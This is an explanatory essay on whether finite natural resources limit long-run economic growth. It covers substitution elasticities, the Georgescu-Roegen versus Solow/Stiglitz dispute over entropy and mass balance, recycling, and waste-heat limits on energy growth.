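On the path in the table, the return on capital starts at 10 percent, is 5 percent after 60 years and falls to 1 percent after 540. With a discount rate of 3 percent, people alive after year 140 would consider the return on their saving too low, and would rather consume more and leave less for later generations. If η is 2, consumption on the path they would judge best eventually falls by about 0.2 percent a year, halving about every 350 years. FAO quotes Dasgupta and Heal's conclusion that a positive rate of impatience, "no matter how small", makes it optimal to let the economy decay, even though decay is avoidable.

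A falling standard of living thus does not prove that natural limits made the fall unavoidable. With technical progress, consumption can grow instead. Couix notes that in Stiglitz's discounted version, consumption per person grows in the long run if and only if the rate of technical progress, λ, divided by the resource exponent, b, exceeds the discount rate. With an exponent of 0.05 and a discount rate of 3 percent, progress must exceed only 0.15 percent a year, but that low threshold depends on the same generous arithmetic as before.

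Dasgupta and Heal also considered a sudden breakthrough, such as a lasting source of energy, that would make the exhaustible resource inessential at some unknown date. Economists call this a backstop technology. Groth describes later work by Dasgupta, Heal and others in which the chance of a breakthrough acts, under certain conditions, like an addition to the discount rate. If a replacement may arrive next year, there is less reason to save the resource for the year after. Using the resource faster is then sensible, but it leaves a society worse off if the breakthrough never comes.

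### Elasticity of substitution above, at and below one

All of this depends on the Cobb-Douglas function, which fixes the elasticity of substitution at exactly one. The elasticity is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of one input to another when the inputs' relative price changes by 1 percent. If oil becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to machines and firms raise their ratio of machines to oil by 5 percent, the elasticity is about 0.5.

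To see what other values imply, treat capital and labour as a single bundle X, and choose units so that X, R and Y all equal 1 today. With a resource share of 5 percent, the production function is

Y = (0.95 × X^p + 0.05 × R^p)^(1/p), where p = 1 − 1 ÷ elasticity.

If the elasticity is 2, then p is one half, and with no resource, output is 0.95² × X, or about 90 percent of today's if X is unchanged. The resource is useful but not essential. If the elasticity is 0.5, then p is −1 and the formula becomes Y = 1 ÷ (0.95 ÷ X + 0.05 ÷ R). However much capital and labour people add, output per unit of resource never exceeds 20 times today's level.

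That is the ceiling Q of the finite-system argument. For any constant elasticity below one, its height is 0.05^(1/p):

| Elasticity of substitution | Ceiling on output per unit of resource (today = 1) |
|---|---|
| 2 | none; the resource is inessential |
| 1 | none; the resource is essential |
| 0.9 | about 500 billion |
| 0.8 | 160,000 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 |
| 0 | 1 |

When the elasticity of substitution between capital and resources is below one, a fixed resource stock cannot sustain any positive level of consumption forever without technical progress. But the limit on total consumption is extremely sensitive to the elasticity. An elasticity of 0.9 would give much less reason to worry about the next few centuries than one of 0.5.

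In *Indefinitely Sustained Consumption Despite Exhaustible Natural Resources* (1991), David Cass and Tapan Mitra looked for a condition for sustaining consumption forever that covers production functions in general. Mitra, Asheim and colleagues returned to the problem in *Characterizing the sustainability problem in an exhaustible resource model* (2012). One way to express such a condition is to measure how much of the resource each extra unit of capital requires. Suppose that capital does not wear out and that society wants to consume c every year. If it uses R units of the resource in a year to produce output Y, it has Y − c left to invest, so each extra unit of capital requires R ÷ (Y − c) units of the resource. At each level of capital, society can choose the R that makes this amount as small as possible. It can consume c forever if these smallest amounts, added up over all further units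 of capital from today's stock upwards without end, total no more than the resource stock.

In the Cobb-Douglas case, adding a unit of capital uses the least resource when investment equals b × Y, which is Hartwick's rule again. In the example, the amount needed for each further unit is then inversely proportional to the sixth power of capital, and the total is finite. If resource productivity has a ceiling Q, each further unit of capital requires at least 1 ÷ Q units of the resource, so adding capital endlessly would exhaust any finite stock. If at some point capital can produce c without the resource, no more of the resource is needed.

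The sum runs to infinity, so its result depends on how production works when capital is vast and the resource is almost gone. Stiglitz made this point in his 1979 chapter. Substitution may be easy today but very hard when the resource is nearly exhausted. It may also become easier than it is today, because a high enough price makes a completely different technology worthwhile.

An economy with poor substitution can still grow if technical progress saves resources fast enough. In Groth's version of the model with an elasticity below one, consumption per person can grow steadily if resource-saving progress is faster than labour-saving progress and population growth combined. If labour-saving progress runs at 1.5 percent a year and population grows by 0.5 percent, the resource-saving rate has to exceed 2 percent. This is much more believable than 20 percent, and the coal examples exceed it.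 However, resource-saving progress must continue forever, because it raises the ceiling of 20 in the table only to 20 times whatever it has achieved so far. With poor substitution, endless growth therefore depends on whether such progress has an upper limit.

### Paying for innovation

In Stiglitz's model, technical progress occurs at a constant rate without any spending, but later economists modelled it as the result of research. In a model that Groth presents, society spends part of its output on research, which adds to a stock of knowledge, and knowledge raises output with its own exponent. Groth uses exponents of about 0.2 for capital, 0.6 for labour, 0.1 for the exhaustible resource and 0.1 for land. If population grows, consumption per person can keep growing as long as the exponent on knowledge exceeds 0.2, because more people use the same discoveries. If population is constant, the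 exponent must exceed 0.8, meaning that 1 percent more knowledge would raise output by more than 0.8 percent. Groth considers that assumption too optimistic, since an exponent only slightly above the threshold would allow any desired growth rate.

Adding an exhaustible resource also makes steady growth less fragile in these models. Groth and Schou (2002) observed that the standard models of research-driven growth work only if returns to capital and knowledge together are exactly constant. Groth's model with a non-renewable resource is less restrictive. Slightly increasing returns would normally make growth explode, but the shrinking resource input slows it, so steady growth is possible for a range of values. These results do not show that research actually has such strong effects.

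Lucas Bretschger and Sjak Smulders (2012) modelled an economy with several sectors, a constant labour force, and poor substitution for the resource (an elasticity below one). They found that free markets could still sustain growth, provided that workers move from resource-dependent production into research. Scarcity raises the cost of resource-intensive goods, which frees labour for research. Growth then depends on each researcher continuing to produce enough new ideas, which the model assumes.

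John Hassler, Per Krusell and Conny Olovsson applied a similar idea to data in *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (2021). In their model, firms divide research effort between saving energy and saving capital and labour, and a rise in the price of fuel shifts research towards saving fuel. The elasticity of substitution is near zero from year to year, because a given machine needs a given amount of fuel. Over decades, firms can replace it with a machine that needs less, so the economy can still adapt well in the long run.

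### What the estimates show

Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs are well below one. Edwin van der Werf (2008) estimated production functions for industries in a dozen rich countries, using changes in input prices and quantities over time. Treating capital and labour as a bundle that firms combine with energy, he rejected an elasticity of one and found considerably lower values. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson fitted a similar function to data for the whole US economy and found a short-run elasticity close to zero. They inferred that energy-saving progress sped up when the oil shocks hit in the 1970s, while progress in saving capital and labour slowed, as the theory of directed research predicts.

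Groth reports that an earlier review by Eric Neumayer (2000) of studies of capital and energy found the evidence on substitution inconclusive. Groth also cites Pol Antràs's (2004) estimate that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the United States is between 0.5 and 1, but this estimate is of little help in judging how easily capital can replace oil or copper.

Groth notes that natural resources' share of income has not been rising, even though capital and output have grown much faster than resource use. If the elasticity of substitution were 0.5 and there were no resource-saving technical progress, a fall in resource use to a tenth relative to capital and labour would raise the resource's share from 5 percent to 34 percent. The lack of a rise fits an elasticity of one, but it also fits a low elasticity combined with rapid resource-saving progress. Short-run estimates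 favour the second explanation.

Nobody observes resource-saving progress directly. Researchers infer it as whatever their production function cannot otherwise explain, much as they compute the technology term in IPAT, so assuming a different elasticity gives a different history of progress from the same data. The acceleration after the oil shocks is good evidence that progress responds to prices, since we wouldn't expect a pure residual to jump at that moment, but it doesn't show how far such progress can go.

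Couix finds three meanings of "substitution" in Solow's writings: replacing one resource with another, such as oil with liquefied coal or fossil fuels with solar energy; buying goods that need less of the resource; and building equipment that uses less fuel. The 1974 models contain one resource, one product and one kind of capital, so none of the three appears in them explicitly. Replacing fossil fuels with solar energy is probably the most important in practice, and it replaces a finite stock with a renewable flow. Groth suggests adding a renewable resource to the model for this reason. He shows that with a constant renewable flow, a constant population can maintain a constant level of consumption even if capital wears out and there is no technical progress, though consumption that grows forever still needs progress.

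Better measurements would narrow the range of plausible elasticities but would not settle what happens in the long run. The data cover economies whose resource use per unit of capital changed by perhaps a few times, whereas on Solow's path resource use falls to a millionth of its starting rate. Groth himself doubts that the formula holds so far outside the data. He writes that there must be a minimum amount below which a resource can no longer do its job, so in the very long run an economy must make its non-renewable resources inessential. In 1997 Herman Daly, a former student of Georgescu-Roegen, argued against Solow and Stiglitz on broader physical grounds that no amount of capital can replace the matter and energy it works on.

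## Whether physical laws cap output per unit of resource

Daly took his objection from his teacher, Georgescu-Roegen, who spent his early career on the standard theories of consumption and production but grew dissatisfied with them in the 1960s. In *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (1971), Georgescu-Roegen argued that economists had left out the physics of production. The finite-system argument needs a ceiling on output per unit of resource, and a law of nature is the most promising source of one because no invention could get around it.

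### Energy, entropy and waste

Energy changes form but its total stays the same, which physicists call the first law of thermodynamics. When a steam locomotive burns coal, the energy in the coal equals the energy of the moving train plus the heat that escapes, but the energy becomes less useful. Heat can do work only while it flows from something hot to something colder, so once it has spread into the air it can't power a train. The ocean holds a vast amount of heat that is almost useless because the surroundings are about as warm.

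Entropy measures how far this spreading has gone. *Entropy and the Limits to Growth* (Kümmel, 2024) illustrates it with a messy desk. Nearly all the possible arrangements of pens and papers on a desk are messy, so random changes almost always make a tidy desk untidier. Entropy is a constant times the logarithm of the number of possible arrangements. Coal and rich copper ore have low entropy, while lukewarm air and scattered rust have high entropy. According to the second law of thermodynamics, or entropy law, the entropy of a system that exchanges nothing with its surroundings never falls. People can therefore tidy one place only by creating at least as much disorder somewhere else.

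Georgescu-Roegen described the economy as "a continuous transformation of low entropy into high entropy". People take in fuel, ore and timber and give back heat, smoke and rubbish. They can use a given amount of low entropy only once. He wrote that low entropy is necessary for economic value but not sufficient, since poisonous mushrooms have low entropy and nobody wants them.

Daly, in *Terrestrial and Solar Resources in a Steady State Economy*, separates two sources of low entropy. The sun's supply is practically endless, but it reaches Earth at a fixed rate, and nobody can use tomorrow's sunlight today. Fuels and ores are a stock that people can use up as fast as they like. Georgescu-Roegen concluded that every Cadillac means fewer human lives in the future, because the same low entropy could have made a plough. This supports the premises that Solow and Stiglitz already accepted, that people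 need resources and that the supply is finite. It does not yet show that output per unit of resource has a ceiling.

In 1975 Georgescu-Roegen argued that technology in general faces a limit on output per unit of resource, like the limit on heat engines. The French engineer Sadi Carnot had shown in 1824 that no engine can turn all of its heat into work. The largest possible share is (T1 − T0) ÷ T1, where T1 is the temperature of the heat source and T0 that of the surroundings, both measured from absolute zero. With steam at 800 kelvin and surroundings at 300, the limit is 62.5 percent, whatever the engine's design.

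Couix points out that Georgescu-Roegen first applied Carnot's limit to extracting fuel, where it does not fit. Georgescu-Roegen divided the energy obtained by the energy spent. A well that yields twenty barrels of oil for each barrel spent on drilling scores 20, whereas Carnot's ratio can never reach 1. The well can score above 1 because the oil was already in the ground, and the drilling energy did not turn into oil. Even for engines, Carnot's limit applies only to the work people get from heat, not to the value they get from that work.

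### What capital can replace

In his comment in Smith's 1979 collection, Georgescu-Roegen called Solow and Stiglitz's result a conjuring trick that came from playing with formulas on paper. Capital can replace a dwindling resource in their models, but making capital uses resources, so he argued that endless growth in capital would soon exhaust the resource.

This objection fails as it stands because the models already count the resource used to make capital. New capital comes out of yearly output, and producing that output uses the resource. In Solow's example, society can add to its capital every year from a finite resource stock because output per unit of resource rises fast enough. Couix concludes that the objection works only if output per unit of resource has a ceiling, which Georgescu-Roegen needed to prove.

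Georgescu-Roegen had a better argument about capital. He called agents such as ovens and bakers "funds", and the materials they turn into products, such as flour, "flows". More or better funds can cut waste, but "no agent can create the material on which it works". A finer saw gets more planks out of a log, but never more wood than the log contains. This limit is real, but Couix notes that it holds only for materials, and only if the product stays the same. For services, Georgescu-Roegen simply asserted that a limit exists.

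### The mass-balance argument

Baumgärtner (2003), in *The Inada conditions for material resource inputs reconsidered*, which a journal published in 2004, turned the point about planks into a proof. Suppose that R kilograms of some material enter a factory, which makes Y kilograms of a product and W kilograms of waste. Let ρ be the smallest share of the material that the product can contain, and µ the share in the waste. Matter does not vanish, so at that minimum

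R = ρ × Y + µ × W.

The waste cannot weigh less than nothing, so ρ × Y is at most R, which gives

Y ÷ R ≤ 1 ÷ ρ.

If each kilogram of product must contain at least 100 grams of a material, one kilogram of the material makes at most ten kilograms of product. Pure iron screws contain only iron, so a kilogram of iron makes at most a kilogram of screws. The same limit applies to the extra output from each additional kilogram of material.

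This contradicts the Inada conditions, which growth theorists usually assume. Under these conditions, the extra output from one more unit of an input rises without limit as the amount of that input shrinks towards zero. The Cobb-Douglas function has this property, which is why the economy described earlier, using a millionth of its resource, made 500,000 times as much from each unit. By contrast, a screw factory that wastes half its iron can at most double its output per kilogram of iron, whatever machines it buys.

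The ceiling can remain even if firms can switch materials. Baumgärtner models an economy where firms turn any number of materials into intermediate goods, then combine those into one final good, with no limit on substitution at either stage. The ceiling holds for every material that the final good contains, and a physical good must contain at least one. It need not hold for a material that helps to make the good but does not end up in it, such as a catalyst. He concludes that the question needs a separate answer for each material, depending on which materials people's goods contain, in what proportions, and how both change over time.

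The ceiling is on mass, not value. Baumgärtner measures Y in kilograms, but in the growth models Y is the value of output. The two are related by

value per kilogram of material = kilograms of product per kilogram of material × value per kilogram of product.

Conservation of mass limits the kilograms of goods that a kilogram of resource can yield, but not the value of each kilogram of goods. Tiny screws for spectacles can sell for far more per kilogram than screws for floorboards, and Baumgärtner himself exempts "immaterial" services. His proof shows that each unit of physical consumption needs a fixed minimum of resources, which was already close to a truism. A production function with output measured in value can satisfy the Inada conditions without breaking any law of physics, although that doesn't make it a good description of the economy.

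### The exchange of 1997

Solow and Stiglitz had not really answered the criticisms of the 1970s. In 1997, three years after Georgescu-Roegen's death, the journal *Ecological Economics* devoted an issue, edited by Daly, to his work. The issue included one of Daly's papers, "Georgescu-Roegen versus Solow/Stiglitz". The editorial, *Answering Georgescu-Roegen* (1997), describes this paper as almost a direct challenge and says the journal therefore invited Solow and Stiglitz to respond.

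Daly's main example was a cake. He granted that the Solow-Stiglitz production function requires some flour, sugar and eggs as well as a cook and a kitchen. But it also implies that a cook could make the cake a thousand times bigger with no extra ingredients, just by stirring faster and using bigger bowls and ovens. With the exponents used earlier, 0.05 for the resource and 0.95 for capital and labour together, a cake that size would take about 1,440 times as many cooks and kitchens. Daly thought the formula only appeared to respect the conservation of matter. Couix notes that this changed the argument, because Georgescu-Roegen had started from energy and the entropy law, whereas Daly relied on the conservation of mass.

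Daly also complained that the models blur the difference between substituting one input for another with existing techniques and doing so with new ones. People know only so many techniques at any moment, so output per unit of resource has a ceiling that only new technology can raise. According to Couix, accepting this would rule out the Cobb-Douglas function. That would weaken Solow's result far more than Stiglitz's, because Solow relied on capital alone, while Stiglitz relied on technical progress, which might still make up for dwindling resources in a different formula. The dispute would then be about whether technical progress itself has a limit.

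Solow replied that the entropy law has no immediate practical importance for modelling "a brief instant of time in a small corner of the universe". Daly answered that the law has everyday consequences, for example that nobody can burn the same lump of coal twice. Daly was right about this, since the law came out of the study of steam engines and Solow himself had written in 1974 that thermodynamics limits recycling. Solow also said that the essential issue was replacing nonrenewable resources with renewable ones. That view is sensible, but his 1974 model had no renewable resource.

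Stiglitz (1997), in *Georgescu-Roegen versus Solow/Stiglitz*, replied that such growth models help to answer questions about the next 50 to 60 years. Economists write them as if they ran to infinity, but "no one takes these limits seriously", if only because exponential population growth would cause unimaginable crowding. Over the shorter period, he argued, more precise machines waste less material, and technical change reduces the resources needed for each unit of output, which he measured by the value of its services and not in physical units. He did not dispute the laws of thermodynamics, and he conceded that a pound of aluminium still contains a pound of aluminium. But a soda can, he noted, used far less of it than a few years earlier, and a calculator weighing ounces did the work of machines that once weighed many pounds.

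Daly and several other contributors protested that the 50-to-60-year horizon was an excuse invented for the occasion. This was unfair to Stiglitz, who had set aside very long-run problems, including those from thermodynamics, in his 1979 chapter. The complaint has more force against the 1974 work. Solow asked what level of consumption people could maintain forever, and his condition that capital's exponent must exceed the resource's matters only if time is endless. Over 60 years, a society with equal exponents only needs a larger stock.

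Georgescu-Roegen had also anticipated the defence in 1979. He argued that if economists claim only that growth can continue in the immediate future, their models give no assurance that the species will survive. If they mean that growth can continue in every "immediate future" to come, they are claiming that it can continue for ever, and they need to defend that claim.

In his reply, Stiglitz concedes an important point to the finite-system argument. If the infinite limits of the models shouldn't be taken seriously, the models aren't evidence that consumption can grow without bound, or even stay constant forever. They show only that endless growth is consistent with some assumptions about production. But Stiglitz did not accept that resource productivity has a ceiling. The problem he mentioned was crowding, which is closer to the claim that population has a ceiling. He also measured output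 in value, and so rejected Daly's step from limits on ingredients to limits on GDP.

Both men could easily be right. If throughput is constant, 60 years of growth at 2 percent a year requires resource productivity to reach 3.3 times its starting level. A ceiling on productivity at four times the 1997 level would therefore allow growth throughout Stiglitz's period and stop it about ten years later.

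Solow seems to have moved further than Stiglitz. Couix reports that in 2009 Solow called the idea of a backstop technology, such as energy from sun and wind, "more realistic" than his own 1974 exercise as a guide to the distant future. Couix reads this as a concession. It probably is one about living off an exhaustible stock, but Solow did not concede that output has a ceiling once the economy no longer depends on that stock.

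Critics also tend to quote Solow's earlier work unfairly. Herbert, Giraud and colleagues (2023), in *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential*, cite his remark that the world can in effect "get along without natural resources". Kümmel quotes more of the passage, in which Solow adds that catastrophe is unavoidable if output per unit of resource has a ceiling not far above today's level. Solow was describing two possible worlds, and economists cannot tell from the theory alone which one we live in.

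### Whether people can recycle matter for ever

By 1979 Georgescu-Roegen thought that matter might prove scarcer than energy. Sunlight keeps arriving, but Earth exchanges almost no matter with space, and materials wear away. Coins lose metal in people's pockets and tyres leave rubber on the road. He came to believe that people can never recover all of this scattered matter, however much energy they use, and he wanted to call this a fourth law of thermodynamics.

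If Georgescu-Roegen was right that some material is lost in each round of use, no constant level of material consumption can last forever. As he said in 1977, this applies to Daly's preferred steady-state economy, with its constant population and stock of goods, as much as to a growing one. Couix knows of no formal answer from Daly. In his article on solar and terrestrial resources, Daly accepts that the terrestrial stocks will eventually run out and recommends the steady state for a long future, not an infinite one.

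Physicists have mostly rejected the fourth law. Kümmel reports a consensus that the entropy law already covers the scattering of matter as well as energy. Herbert and colleagues agree, and describe recycling as concentrating diluted matter, which takes a calculable amount of energy. The entropy law forbids a fall in entropy only in a system that exchanges nothing with its surroundings. Earth receives concentrated energy from the sun and sends heat into space, so people can use sunlight to gather scattered atoms.

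The theoretical cost is surprisingly small. To take one mole of a substance (a fixed number of atoms, about 64 grams for copper) out of a very dilute mixture, the least possible work is about

R × T × ln(1 ÷ x),

where R is here the gas constant, T the temperature and x the fraction of the mixture that the substance makes up. For copper at one part in a billion in water, this comes to about 0.22 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. But that kilogram is spread through some 280,000 tonnes of water, and lifting the water by one metre takes about 770 kilowatt-hours. Georgescu-Roegen was therefore wrong that no amount of energy could do it, but he had good reason to doubt that anyone would. In practice it is much cheaper to keep copper from scattering in the first place.

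Recycling then depends on a lasting supply of energy, and Daly doubts that sunlight alone can provide it. Solar collectors are made of mined minerals and wear out. The system can sustain itself only if the collectors yield enough energy to recover their materials and replace worn-out collectors, with some left over for everything else. Daly admits that this is hard to calculate, since it is unclear whether to count the energy used by the miners' families or by the teachers who trained the engineers. As a practical test, he proposes taxing fossil carbon heavily or capping its extraction, then seeing whether solar technologies are still profitable.

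If a fixed amount of metal can circulate indefinitely, the harshest conclusion of the finite-system argument, that consumption must eventually fall towards zero, no longer follows for metals. The limit becomes the yearly flow of energy. Herbert and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a model that tracks matter, energy and money together. In the model, an economy that relies entirely on nonrenewable resources ends up with almost no activity. One that recycles can last, and can even grow moderately for a time, but the speed at which nature regenerates caps it, because recycling takes energy too. However, the model treats the economy's output as the "useful work" it gets from matter and energy, so a physical limit on useful work is automatically a limit on output. The model therefore cannot show whether value must have a ceiling.

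### From useful work to value

The same gap is why Couix concludes that neither side proved its claim. Solow and Stiglitz assumed in their formulas that output per unit of resource has no ceiling, so the formulas cannot be evidence for that. Georgescu-Roegen and Daly started from real physical laws but never worked out how much value people can get from a given amount of low entropy. Value requires some low entropy, but that alone doesn't limit how much value people can get from it, just as needing paper doesn't limit how good a novel can be.

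Couix also reports that some ecological economists shared the doubt. Robert Ayres agreed in 1997 that services have a material base, but saw no finite upper limit on the services people can get from a given material, since they can reuse, repair and recycle it. Ayres didn't prove that the services can increase without end, so this doesn't settle the matter either.

Furse (2025), in *Are there biophysical limits to technical change?*, approaches the problem through exergy, the part of energy that can do useful work. He splits output per worker into three ratios:

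GDP per worker = exergy per worker × useful work per unit of exergy × GDP per unit of useful work.

Exergy here is what people buy as electricity, petrol or gas, and useful work includes heat and light as well as motion. Worldwide, exergy per worker has stayed roughly level since the 1970s. Useful work per unit of exergy cannot exceed 100 percent, and practical limits are much lower. No known physical law limits the third ratio.

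Furse illustrates the losses with a coal power station and a light bulb. The coal contains 0.27 units of exergy, the electricity 0.08 and the light 0.02. The bulb therefore turns 25 percent of the electricity's exergy into light, but only about 7.4 percent of the coal's exergy ends up as light. Perfect conversion would give 13.5 times as much light from the same coal. Improvement at 2 percent a year would reach that limit in about 131 years, and Furse expects each further gain to be harder to achieve than the last. He concludes that growth in output per worker will tend to slow. He also finds that most models in ecological economics, a field meant to take physical limits seriously, still assume that productivity can grow exponentially forever.

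Furse's conclusion about GDP also assumes that output rises in proportion to useful work. Some evidence suggests that it does. Across 101 countries, output per worker and useful work per worker are very closely correlated, and no country has high output with little useful work. In the United States, useful work per unit of GDP changed little over a century, though it has fallen somewhat since the 1970s. Furse suspects that some of the recent change reflects finance and revised accounting, noting that the six countries with the most GDP per unit of useful work in 2019 were all tax havens. But he acknowledges that the correlation does not show whether useful work drives output or the reverse. It also covers only economies that have existed so far.

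Even a firm physical limit depends on how we describe the task. Suppose it is freezing outside and a furnace heats a room to 20 degrees Celsius. A furnace that turns 85 percent of its fuel's energy into heat for the room is only about 6 percent efficient in exergy terms, because an ideal heat pump could deliver the same heat with about one-seventeenth of the exergy. No invention can deliver that heat with less exergy than the ideal heat pump. But people want the room to be warm, and better insulation reduces the heat this takes, in principle almost to nothing.

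## Energy growth and the waste-heat limit

The world's total energy use has grown by 2 or 3 percent in a typical year of the past century, despite efficiency gains such as better insulation. Nearly all of that energy ends up as heat. If energy use kept growing at that pace, the heat alone would make Earth uninhabitable within a few centuries, even with an endless supply of clean fuel.

### Why energy use ends as heat

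According to Curtis and Lugauer (2025), in *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, a typical coal power station releases two units of heat for every unit of electricity it makes. The power lines lose another 4 to 10 percent. Friction in a washing machine's motor warms the machine, and a lamp's light warms the walls and furniture. Flanner, Lawrence and colleagues (2009), in *Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models*, estimate that 99.9 percent of the light from an LED (light-emitting diode) never leaves the planet. A little energy stays stored, for example when a crane lifts steel to the top of a tower, but it turns into heat when the steel comes down.

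Only some of this heat is extra. Coal, oil, gas and uranium would have stored their energy for a very long time if nobody had used them. Wind turbines and dams use solar energy that would have become heat anyway. Solar panels are usually darker than the ground, so they absorb some light that would otherwise have been reflected to space. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate that where the ground reflects 30 percent of sunlight, perfectly black and efficient panels would add 30 units of heat for every 100 units of energy they collected, while burning coal adds all 100.

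Waste heat is small today. Balbi and Lingam put it at about 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, against 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases that people have emitted. It is larger in crowded places, and reaches 4.2 watts in the Netherlands. Flanner and colleagues projected a world average of 0.19 watts in 2100, enough to warm whole industrial regions by 0.4 to 0.9 °C.

### Murphy's calculation

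Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and a warmer body radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature (the Stefan–Boltzmann law). The temperature therefore settles where the heat going out equals the heat coming in. Per square metre of surface,

240 + h = σ × T⁴

where 240 watts is the sunlight that Earth absorbs, h is waste heat, σ is a constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸) and T is the temperature in kelvin. Without waste heat, T comes out at 255 kelvin, or −18 °C. The real surface is about 33 degrees warmer because greenhouse gases trap heat, so Murphy simply adds 33:

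surface temperature = ((240 + h) ÷ σ)^(1/4) + 33.

He starts from the 18 terawatts (trillion watts) that people use today and lets energy use grow tenfold a century, or 2.3 percent a year, which is close to the historical trend. His formula then gives these temperatures:

| Years from now | Energy use (terawatts) | Warming from waste heat | Average surface temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 0.01 °C | 15 °C |
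| 100 | 180 | 0.1 °C | 15 °C |
| 200 | 1,800 | 0.9 °C | 16 °C |
| 300 | 18,000 | 9 °C | 24 °C |
| 400 | 180,000 | 65 °C | 80 °C |
| 417 | 264,000 | 85 °C | 100 °C |

After two centuries of continued growth in energy use, waste heat would still be a minor nuisance, but a little over two centuries later it would boil the oceans. At about 400 years, energy use would also exceed the 174,000 terawatts of sunlight that reach Earth. People would need the sun's entire output in about 1,300 years and the output of every star in the Milky Way in about 2,400 years. Light takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so nobody could collect that energy in time.

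Murphy assumes continued growth to show that it leads to absurd results, and writes that the calculation is "in no way meant to be taken as a prediction". He expects the growth of fossil fuels, which drove most of the trend, to end within decades, and notes that energy growth has been weakening for 50 years. The calculation shows that energy use on Earth cannot keep growing at 2.3 percent a year for more than a few centuries, but not what will stop it.

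### How far the date can move

If energy use grows tenfold a century, doubling the limit delays reaching it by only 30 years. Even blocking out all sunlight would delay boiling by only about 17 years in Murphy's formula. The growth rate matters much more. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that the years to boiling are about 10 divided by the growth rate. That is about 1,000 years at 1 percent a year (0.01) and 333 at 3 percent.

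Energy growth has already slowed a lot. In 1969 the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko wrote that at the current rate, heat from human activity would rival heat from the sun in less than two hundred years, and *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024) cites a 1975 calculation that assumed growth of 7 percent a year. The rate is now around 2 percent. In 2025 it was 1.7 percent, and total supply passed 600 exajoules, or about 19 terawatts, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*. If supply kept growing at 1.7 percent a year from that level, waste heat would bring Earth's surface to boiling in about 570 years.

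Nachtrieb and Smith also consider growth of 15 percent a year, the recent rate for artificial intelligence's electricity use, and calculate that boiling would be reached in 67 years. This applies the growth rate of a very small sector to all the world's energy use. The Energy Institute's *Global electrification reaches tipping point as energy demand hits record highs* (2026) puts the electricity use of all data centres in 2025 at 788 terawatt-hours, less than half a percent of total energy supply. At 15 percent a year, data centres would need about 36 years to use as much energy as the whole world uses now. That moves the date to roughly a century away, and sustaining 15 percent growth for that long would be extraordinary.

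Earth would become uninhabitable well before the oceans boiled. Balbi and Lingam collect several lower thresholds. Rapid warming of about 6 °C might cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity, 12 °C could make large regions too hot for people to survive in, and at about 42 °C the planet would begin to lose its water to space. On Murphy's path, warming would reach these levels after about 280, 315 and 375 years.

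Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, instead use a threshold from climate models. Warm air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, which evaporates more water. In the models, this feedback runs away once sunlight is 10 to 21 percent stronger than today, or somewhat more. If waste heat acts like extra sunlight, energy use growing at 2.3 percent a year would reach that threshold in about 300 years.

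These thresholds correspond to roughly 12,000 to 26,000 terawatts, or 700 to 1,400 times today's energy use. Fusion and power beamed down from orbit face the same limit, because their energy would also turn into heat on Earth. Solar power collected on Earth adds less heat, but it cannot exceed the sunlight that arrives. The flow case of the finite-system argument needs a maximum yearly supply that holds for all future technology. The waste-heat limit provides one for energy used on Earth, but not for energy used elsewhere in space.

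People may stop increasing their energy use long before then. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* describes ten imagined scenarios for around the year 3000, and in nine of them energy use is at most about 33 times today's. The scenarios are internally consistent stories that provide little evidence about probability, but they show that a long future does not have to involve energy growth.

### Efficiency has limits of its own

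In a post on Do the Math, Murphy divided economic growth into growth in energy use, gains in efficiency and "everything else", meaning activities such as finance and services that are not closely tied to energy. If energy use stops growing, all further economic growth has to come from efficiency and everything else.

Efficiency gains are running out in some familiar uses. Murphy reports that electric motors are already 80 to 90 percent efficient, and that LEDs are about ten times as efficient as incandescent bulbs and within about a factor of three of the theoretical limit. Lighting has a limit because the eye responds weakly to red and blue, which white light has to contain. In *Maximum Spectral Luminous Efficacy of White Light*, Murphy (2013) calculated that a perfect lamp would give 250 to 370 lumens (a measure of light as the eye perceives it) per watt, depending on how strictly "white"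 is defined. The U.S. Department of Energy's *2018 Solid-State Lighting* (2019) gives a practical limit of 255 lumens per watt for the common kind of LED, which makes white light with a phosphor coating, and a theoretical limit of 325 for LEDs without one.

Lighting efficiency has improved about tenfold a century, and at that rate it would reach its physical limit before 2100. Murphy expects that most uses of energy have much less than a tenfold improvement left. Even a full tenfold gain would sustain growth of 1 percent a year for only about 230 years.

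Abbot and Malani call this argument a category error, giving the familiar reply that GDP measures value, not matter. Their example is a new pill that prevents dementia, which would add a great deal to GDP and take hardly any energy to make. So a limit on lumens per watt does not limit dollars per watt, but Murphy argues separately, based on prices, that GDP must stop growing too.

### Abbot and Malani's population scenarios

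Abbot and Malani applied the growth form of the identity R = N × c ÷ q to power, using income instead of consumption, to see how long growth could last. Between 1965 and 2020, population grew by 1.54 percent a year, income per person by 1.73 percent and the productivity of power by 1.2 percent, so power use grew by 2.07 percent. They kept productivity growing at 1.2 percent and changed the other rates. The last column comes from their formula for the runaway greenhouse.

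| Scenario | Population growth | Growth of income per person | Growth of power use | Years to the runaway greenhouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates of 1965 to 2020 continue | 1.54% | 1.73% | 2.07% | 330 to 370 |
| Population stays constant | 0 | 1.73% | 0.53% | 1,300 to 1,440 |
| Constant population, slower income growth | 0 | 1.2% | 0 | never |
| Falling population | −0.53% | 1.73% | 0 | never |

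For a constant population, Abbot and Malani themselves give 1,500 to 2,000 years, apparently because they multiply the 300 years by a rounded factor of five. They also write that income growth of 1.36 percent would postpone the limit indefinitely, but by their own figures growth has to fall to 1.2 percent. At 1.36 percent, the limit would still arrive after more than 4,000 years. These slips hardly affect the main point that slower population growth delays the waste-heat limit by about a thousand years. Demographers expect the world's population to stop growing within decades.

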